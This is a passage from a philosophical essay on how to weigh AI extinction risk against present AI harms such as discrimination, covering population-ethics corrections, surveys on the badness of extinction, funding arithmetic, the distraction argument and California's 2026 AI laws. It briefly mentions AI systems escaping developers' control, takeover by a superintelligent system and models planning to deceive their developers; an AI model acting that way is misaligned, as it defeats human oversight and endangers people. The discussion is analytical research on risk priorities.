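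Settling space might add less to the case for preventing extinction than longtermists hope. In Christian Tarsney's model, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad allows each colony 1,000 years to fill up before its people move to a star five light-years away, which slows the expansion to about half a percent of the speed of light. At Tarsney's speed, work on extinction risk does more good than global health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3 percent a century. With Thorstad's slower settlement, the later risk has to be below about 0.15 percent a century.

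The table applies these corrections to a cut of 0.1 percentage points in this century's risk. The last column leaves out the 8.2 million living people whom the cut would save in expectation.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives at stake | Future lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious scenario | 100 trillion | 100 billion |
| Ten billion people a century, 0.1 percent risk in each | 10 trillion | 10 billion |
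| Ten billion people a century, 1 percent risk in each | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| Ten billion people a century, 20 percent risk in each | 40 billion | 40 million |
| Low birth rates, no later catastrophe | 20 to 30 billion | 20 to 30 million |

Even in the last two rows, future people add two to five times as much as the living. On the total view, extinction would therefore still be worse than the deaths it caused, though not thousands of times worse. The corrections matter more to someone who gives possible people some weight, but less than they give people who exist anyway. If each possible person counts for 1 percent as much as an existing person, the 100 billion future lives in the first row still outweigh the living by more than 100 to one. The 40 million in the fourth row would count as only 400,000, about a twentieth of the 8.2 million.

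### Replies to Thorstad

Longtermists can reply that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis, and Toby Ord has defended it. If it is true, surviving this century would secure most of the long future. Thorstad thinks that if existential risk starts high, the hypothesis is the only clearly viable way to show that reducing that risk has astronomical value. But he also sees reasons to doubt that the risk will fall so far. New technology may protect us from some dangers, but it also creates others.

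Another reply is that digital minds might come much closer to filling the available space, because falling birth rates needn't apply to them and their designers could make them value expansion. Thorstad grants this, but points out that longtermists might then want to put the safety of digital populations ahead of that of human ones, which few people who worry about human extinction have in mind.

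The strongest reply may be that we should average over our uncertainty. Suppose we are 99 percent sure that every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, but allow a 1 percent chance that the danger will soon pass and 100 trillion people will follow. That 1 percent chance adds a trillion lives to the expected total, 25 times as many as the other scenario adds. The cut of 0.1 percentage points would then save more than a billion future lives in expectation.

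This reply makes the priority of preventing extinction depend on a small chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively reject the charge that this is fanatical, but they consider it one of the most pressing objections to their view. Someone who accepts Curran's objection to adding up tiny risk reductions can't use the reply at all. Thorstad adds that if earlier models left out three important factors, they have probably left out others, so we should be less confident in any of these totals.

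### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Parfit's guess about what most people think turned out to be right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted participants who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

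The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the question. Besides the plain version, one asked about zebras instead of humans, one had people become sterile instead of dying, one added a reminder about long-term consequences, and one described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. They used only the plain and happy-future versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

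| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's 99 percent with 80 percent to make humanity's recovery more plausible. The change should also have made it easier to find extinction uniquely bad, since extinction now meant the deaths of another 20 percent of the population instead of another 1 percent. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version.

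These answers are evidence against widespread belief in the universality premise. The last outcome in the plain version kills everyone, so anyone who thought a harm counts for extra because it reaches everyone had a reason to find that outcome uniquely bad. Participants were about twice as likely to find it uniquely bad when the researchers reminded them of the future, though the reminder doesn't change how many people the catastrophe kills. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the loss of the species, although the sterility result in the American sample was not statistically significant.

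Participants given the happy-future version also read that humanity would recover its original size after the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from happiness alone. The reminder may also have led participants to guess which answer the researchers wanted. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this doesn't show that their view is correct.

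For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China, but did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes. Between 66 and 70 percent of participants in three surveys said extinction within a century would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In the earlier study, 78 percent of Americans had called extinction bad, but they were offered only two answers. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first two resemble Parfit's reasons.

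People surveyed thought extinction was bad but did not make preventing it their top priority. In a survey of 251 Americans, preventing extinction ranked sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent but thought it would have to be 30 percent for prevention to become society's highest priority. Coleman and colleagues lowered this threshold by first asking about a risk to a city of one million people. They also taught some participants to calculate expected value. Neither intervention changed how people ranked extinction against other problems. Participants may have had moral reasons for putting current suffering first, but the surveys did not examine these closely.

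### Disasters that reach everyone but take no future

Imagine that everyone has been infertile for decades and a disaster kills the last 1,000 people alive. Humanity would have died out anyway, so it is hard to see why these deaths should count for more than 1,000 deaths in an earthquake today. They might even count for less, since nobody is left to grieve. If killing everyone alive made a disaster worse in itself, this would be one of the worst in history.

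The universality premise is even weaker when we compare a disaster that strikes every group with one that destroys a few. In *When Languages Die* (2007), the linguist K. David Harrison counted only about eight million speakers of the 3,500 or so smallest languages, which make up about half the world's languages. If a disaster killed eight million people at random, about one in 1,000 speakers of each language would die, and nearly all the languages would survive. If it instead killed the speakers of the smallest languages, about half the world's languages would disappear. Anyone who considers extinction especially bad because it destroys cultures should think the concentrated disaster worse, although the random one comes closer to affecting every group.

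### Peoples who have already lived through an apocalypse

Some peoples have already suffered this kind of loss. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 90 percent of the Indigenous population of the Americas had died by 1600, mostly of diseases that Europeans brought. That share is larger than in the near-extinction in Schubert's experiment and not far below Parfit's 99 percent.

The philosopher Kyle Whyte, a citizen of the Potawatomi Nation, argues in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have called a dystopia. They have lost land, and with it plants, animals and ways of life. Writers who describe climate change as a coming apocalypse tend to overlook this. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue more broadly in *Worlding Beyond 'the' 'End' of 'the World'* (2020) that much writing about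 the end of the world treats threats to white people's way of life as threats to humanity, and ignores peoples whose worlds colonizers have already destroyed.

Parfit's reason about lost happiness applies only in part to the destruction of a single people. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come and everyone alive today would have the same number of descendants. Each death then prevents about 12,000 future lives, whether the victims are all of humanity or a people of 50,000, though the total loss is far greater if everyone dies. But other people usually settle the land of a destroyed people and raise children there, so the number of future people may hardly change. On the total view, the destruction of a people is then not much worse than the same number of deaths elsewhere. After human extinction, nobody would take the victims' place, unless we count digital minds or another species.

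The reason about ideal goods applies much more directly. A language may contain stories and knowledge of plants that exist nowhere else, and a people's way of life is a project that outsiders can't simply take over. The value of these things doesn't depend much on how many people share them, since a language with 5,000 speakers can be as rich as one with 50 million. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of art, knowledge or human history should therefore see the destruction of a people of 5,000 as much worse than 5,000 scattered deaths.

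It would still be a smaller loss than human extinction, which would destroy every people along with everything they share. People can also sometimes revive a dead language, but nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. The linguist Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began reviving Wampanoag from old documents in the 1990s, when nobody had spoken it for more than a century.

Whyte, Mitchell and Chaudhury are therefore right that a world can end locally, and that some of what makes extinction terrible has already happened to particular peoples. So a harm can have extra weight because it threatens to end something irreplaceable, even if it leaves most of humanity untouched. This doesn't make human extinction less bad, least of all for the descendants of those who survived these earlier losses.

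Most present AI harms don't warrant this extra weight. A wrongful arrest, a rejected job application or a sexual deepfake can ruin a person's life without threatening the survival of a people or a language. The loss of small languages might warrant it if young speakers give up their own language because AI systems work well only in major ones, but nobody knows how large that effect will be.

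## From moral weight to the division of money and effort

How much each harm matters is only part of deciding where the next dollar should go. The choice depends on marginal value, which is the good that one more dollar or researcher would do on top of what everybody else is doing. A problem can matter nine times as much as another and still be the worse place to give if donors have already paid for the best work on it.

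### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often break marginal value into three factors:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of the problem solved) × (share solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

The first factor is scale, or how much better things would be if we solved a given share of the problem. The second is tractability, or how large a share we would solve by adding, say, 10 percent to the resources. The third is neglectedness, which is high when few resources already go to the problem. For example, an extra $1 million adds 20 percent to a $5 million budget but only about 1 percent to a $95 million budget.

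The moral weight of a harm affects only its scale. How much it affects the best division of money depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so going from $5 million to $10 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. Suppose that catastrophic risk has nine times the weight of present AI harms, and that donors spend *C* million dollars on the first and *P* million on the second. The total good is then

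9 ln *C* + ln *P*,

and a small extra gift does good at a rate of 9/*C* for catastrophic risk and 1/*P* for present harms. The best division makes the two rates equal, which happens when *C* is nine times *P*.

| Division of $100 million (catastrophic risk / present harms) | Rate for catastrophic risk | Rate for present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95 / 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

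If present harms get 5% of spending, the next dollar does about twice as much good there as in the area that gets the other 95%, even though present harms have a ninth of that area's weight. New donors should give to present harms until spending on them reaches about $10.6 million.

With constant returns the total is 9*C* + *P*, and every dollar should go to catastrophic risk. An individual donor faces almost constant returns even when returns are logarithmic for the field as a whole, because her gift is too small to change either cause's rate of return noticeably. She should therefore give all of it to whichever cause has the higher rate at the time. Returns can also rise at first, since a civil rights lawsuit that runs out of money before trial may achieve nothing.

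Changing the moral weights has a fairly small effect on this division. If the wrong of discrimination made present harms one and a half times as bad, the best division would move from 90/10 to about 86/14. If a funder counted the victims of present harms at half weight because they belong to minorities, it would move to about 95/5. But a funder who gave every victim full weight and thought money was half as effective against present harms would also choose 95/5.

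If the weights are very unequal, present harms get little money even with logarithmic returns. A funder who gave catastrophic risk 12,000 times the weight of present harms would spend about $8,300 of every $100 million on present harms.

### Money and people on each side

There seems to be no current count that measures spending on both causes in the same way. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that longtermism receives outsized resources, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That figure comes from an overview published in 2023, so it excludes later grants, and it appears to combine several years of giving. Ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to work on current harms, but they did not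 say by when.

Dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless, because one foundation had given the first amount and ten foundations had promised the second. Neither figure includes what AI companies spend on the safety of their own products or what governments spend on enforcing discrimination law.

Loi and colleagues also looked at job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025. They found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on what they call more speculative scenarios. They give no count, and the comparison covers only two companies on one day.

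Academic publications give a rough idea of how many people work on each side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keyword lists and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They use "AI ethics" for research on bias and other harms of systems in use, and "AI safety" for research on robustness, control and existential risk.

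| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

The two fields are about the same size by this count, which is far from a 95/5 division. But it leaves out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, and the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who do much of the work on present harms. "Safety" is also much broader than catastrophic risk. It includes protecting today's systems against attack, so a researcher who makes a chatbot harder to misuse may be reducing fraud this year.

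It is also harder to move people between causes than to move money. If present harms are the neglected cause and an average researcher would do twice as much good there, a specialist who is five times as productive in AI safety should still work on safety.

### The distraction argument

Critics of extinction research often say it takes attention and money away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews.

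1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, it helps companies turn public discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

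For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm about existential risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco, where they played down the risks. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

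They are right that the critics have offered little evidence. But growing attention to both extinction and present harms doesn't show whether present harms would have received more attention without the talk of extinction. A critic also needs to show only one of the four effects. If legislators have time for only one AI bill a year, for example, talk of extinction could displace present harms whether or not it also raises investment. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

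### An experiment with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a different topic: existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

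The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple testing (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The reported *p*-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so that experiment makes a large drop unlikely but can't rule out a small one. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

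A forum post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because reading five headlines in one sitting is weak exposure compared with years of news coverage. More importantly, the distraction argument is mostly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. If a foundation moves $10 million from one program to another, the first program loses that money even if the foundation's staff remain worried about both problems.

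### California's laws of September 2026

California is a test of whether lawmakers can deal with both kinds of risk at once. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors will have to register with the state from 2029, but companies do not have to buy an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 September he ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. The order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside the companies that build the most advanced models, and of an AI "kill switch" that the government could verify.

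On 30 September, the last day he could act, Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, it bars employers from firing or disciplining workers solely on an automated system's decision. He had also signed a law protecting children who use companion chatbots. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state already had laws on deepfakes and a 2025 law requiring developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

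So in one month, concern about the most powerful models did not stop the state from passing a law on unfair dismissal. The main opposition to SB 947 came from a business group, which thought its definitions were too broad. The audit laws could help with both problems, because they cover any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, not only audits involving the most advanced models. The same registered auditors might check both a developer's plans for preventing a catastrophe and an employer's hiring software.

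Still, California is only one state, and its legislature is unusually active. Enforcing a law also takes more money than passing it, so the state's regulators may later have to choose between inspecting AI developers and investigating dismissals. Nobody knows whether SB 947 would have been stronger if lawmakers had paid less attention to catastrophic risk.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

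If AI ethics and AI safety researchers worked closely together, the next grant might often help both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety. They scored each paper on how seriously it discusses the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns.

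They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 mention both sets of concerns without really connecting them, 59 try to bridge the fields, and 32 attack the other side's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, though only 1.5 percent of ethics papers did so.

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures don't come from independent judgments. They checked only 100 of the more than 3,000 papers that the model had classified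 as disengaged, and may have missed some that do discuss the other field.

The word "disengaged" can also suggest more hostility than there is. There is no particular reason for a paper on errors in medical software to discuss AI takeover, and about a third of safety papers cite or mention the other field without going further. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. But their percentages for the whole network and for each field are consistent only if mixed authors are left out or assigned to one field, and about half of authors with two or more papers are mixed.

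The two fields do work on several of the same problems:

- AI systems whose reasoning people can't follow
- tests that fail to measure what they claim to measure
- missing information about training data
- systems that do worse in new conditions than in training
- malicious use
- weak or uncoordinated regulation

Research on these problems could serve both causes, but it won't automatically do so because researchers may have different goals. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected job applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher may want to detect whether a model is planning to deceive its developers. Other problems belong almost entirely to one side. Only the ethics papers dealt with facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, and only the safety papers used the language of catastrophic risk.

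### How present harms could lead to larger ones

Reducing a present harm might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust, gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

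Loi and colleagues describe one such path, in which human rights violations erode democracy, coordination then fails, and society can no longer deal with existential threats. They call this as plausible a route to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI, but admit that researchers would need to study how far longtermists neglect it. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make the related suggestion that solidarity among people alive today builds the trust countries need to deal with large threats together.

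These indirect effects could be large or negligible. Suppose a program against AI fraud and false news does as much direct good as saving 50 lives. If it also lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it saves another eight lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. If it lowers the chance by one in ten million, it saves about 820. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these cases. Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of false precision, but any number for their own path would be just as speculative.

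Appealing to accumulative risk also may not help the victims of discrimination. It gives most weight to the harms that most damage institutions, which need not be the ones that hurt the victims most. Election manipulation might rank first, while the wrongful arrest of a few Black men might count for very little. Anyone who thinks those arrests matter because of what they do to the men should not base the case for preventing them on their effect on the survival of civilization.

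A present injustice could also matter more if it lasts. A thousand wrongful arrests a year come to 10,000 if police fix the software after ten years, but to 500,000 if the practice continues for 500 years. If AI systems helped one group keep another permanently powerless, the result could be an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. Swoboda and colleagues count only extinction as an existential catastrophe, which makes present injustice and existential risk look more separate than they may be.

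Most biased software will not last 500 years, because companies replace software often. Bias is more likely to last where its victims can't vote or sue and the people in power benefit from it. The argument from lasting injustice is therefore strongest for the surveillance of minorities in authoritarian states and weaker for a hiring tool in a country with effective courts.

### Where the remedies diverge

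Some remedies help with one kind of harm but not the other. A pause in training new models would not help a woman jailed because of software that police bought years ago, and correcting that software would not stop a future system from escaping its developers' control. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which would be ineffective against a takeover according to some theories of existential risk.

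Other remedies for one kind of harm can worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalized groups. They also describe a disagreement about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models can keep a few companies from controlling the technology, but criminals can download them too. A foundation that funds campaigns both for and against open models may be paying for efforts that cancel each other out.

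### Proposals for setting priorities

Jecker and colleagues propose a "wide-angle lens", which means considering AI extinction risk alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and also considering AI's present harms and possible benefits. They ask for special attention to historically disadvantaged groups. They also say our response to AI extinction risk should be proportionate to our response to those other dangers, since it would be inconsistent to halt AI and do little about nuclear weapons.

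That is a useful check, but it could equally show that we should do more about nuclear weapons. It also depends on their assumption that the other dangers are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence, for which they give no estimates. Their list makes it harder to forget a problem, but it doesn't show how much a funder should spend on each one.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, would use ordinary risk management. They place each risk in a matrix by likelihood and impact. In their tentative example, extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while discrimination is almost certain but has a lower impact. Managers can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Effort should be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. Sætra and Danaher compare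 this to a chemical company that prevents spills today and also prepares for a future when it can't run on fossil fuels.

A matrix of likelihood and impact covers roughly the same information as scale, and by itself doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. According to the textbook that Sætra and Danaher draw on, managers should also consider how much further they can improve their control of a risk, which is close to tractability. A funder who also considered current spending, an indicator of neglectedness, would have all three factors.

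Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse, because those critics see the choice of which risks to measure as political. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who focus on extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. The matrix also doesn't record who bears a risk. It would treat 1,000 wrongful arrests the same whether or not the victims all came from one ethnic group, unless someone counted discrimination as part of the impact.

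AlgorithmWatch puts rights first. Loi and colleagues want assessments of how an AI system affects fundamental rights, more say for the people affected, investigations of concrete harms, and safeguards for an uncertain future. They reject calculations that let a benefit elsewhere outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also argue that longtermists would have to give up their method to treat present harms as comparably important, because under that method the number of future people outweighs everything else.

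They are right about a funder who uses a weight of 12,000 to one. But not everyone who worries about catastrophe uses such weights, and a 9-to-1 weight with diminishing returns leaves present harms a tenth of the money. Their proposal is most useful to governments and developers, which have duties not to violate rights themselves, and less useful to a donor choosing between two groups that both protect rights. An AI catastrophe that killed people would violate their rights too, so a donor who puts rights first still has to compare how many people each group could protect and how likely each is to succeed.

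### Dividing a budget under moral uncertainty

A funder may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and is 60 percent confident in full aggregation, which it thinks gives catastrophic risk nine times the weight of present harms. It is 40 percent confident in partial aggregation, which it thinks gives present harms four times the weight of catastrophic risk. One method is to divide the budget in proportion to the foundation's confidence in each view, then spend each share according to that view. With logarithmic returns, the money would go as follows.

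| | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation, $60 million | $54 million | $6 million |
| Partial aggregation, $40 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| Total | $62 million | $38 million |

William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend another method, which is to multiply the value each theory gives an option by one's confidence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. The outcome depends on the size of each theory's numbers. If full aggregation uses weights of 9,000 and 1,000, and partial aggregation uses 1 and 4, the foundation should spend about $90 million on catastrophic risk under this method. Partial aggregation has almost no influence, although the foundation gives it a 40 percent chance of being right. Loi and colleagues object that some moral claims, such as a duty to respect human dignity, don't come in amounts that one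 can add up.

Giving each view its own share avoids that problem, but a view on which a decision hardly matters would get as much money as one on which it matters enormously. The shares also work poorly if they fund opposite campaigns, as they might with open-weight models. The foundation should first look for projects that both views justify, such as funding auditors who can check for discrimination and dangerous capabilities. If it were 90 percent confident in full aggregation, it would still spend $17 million of its $100 million on present harms.
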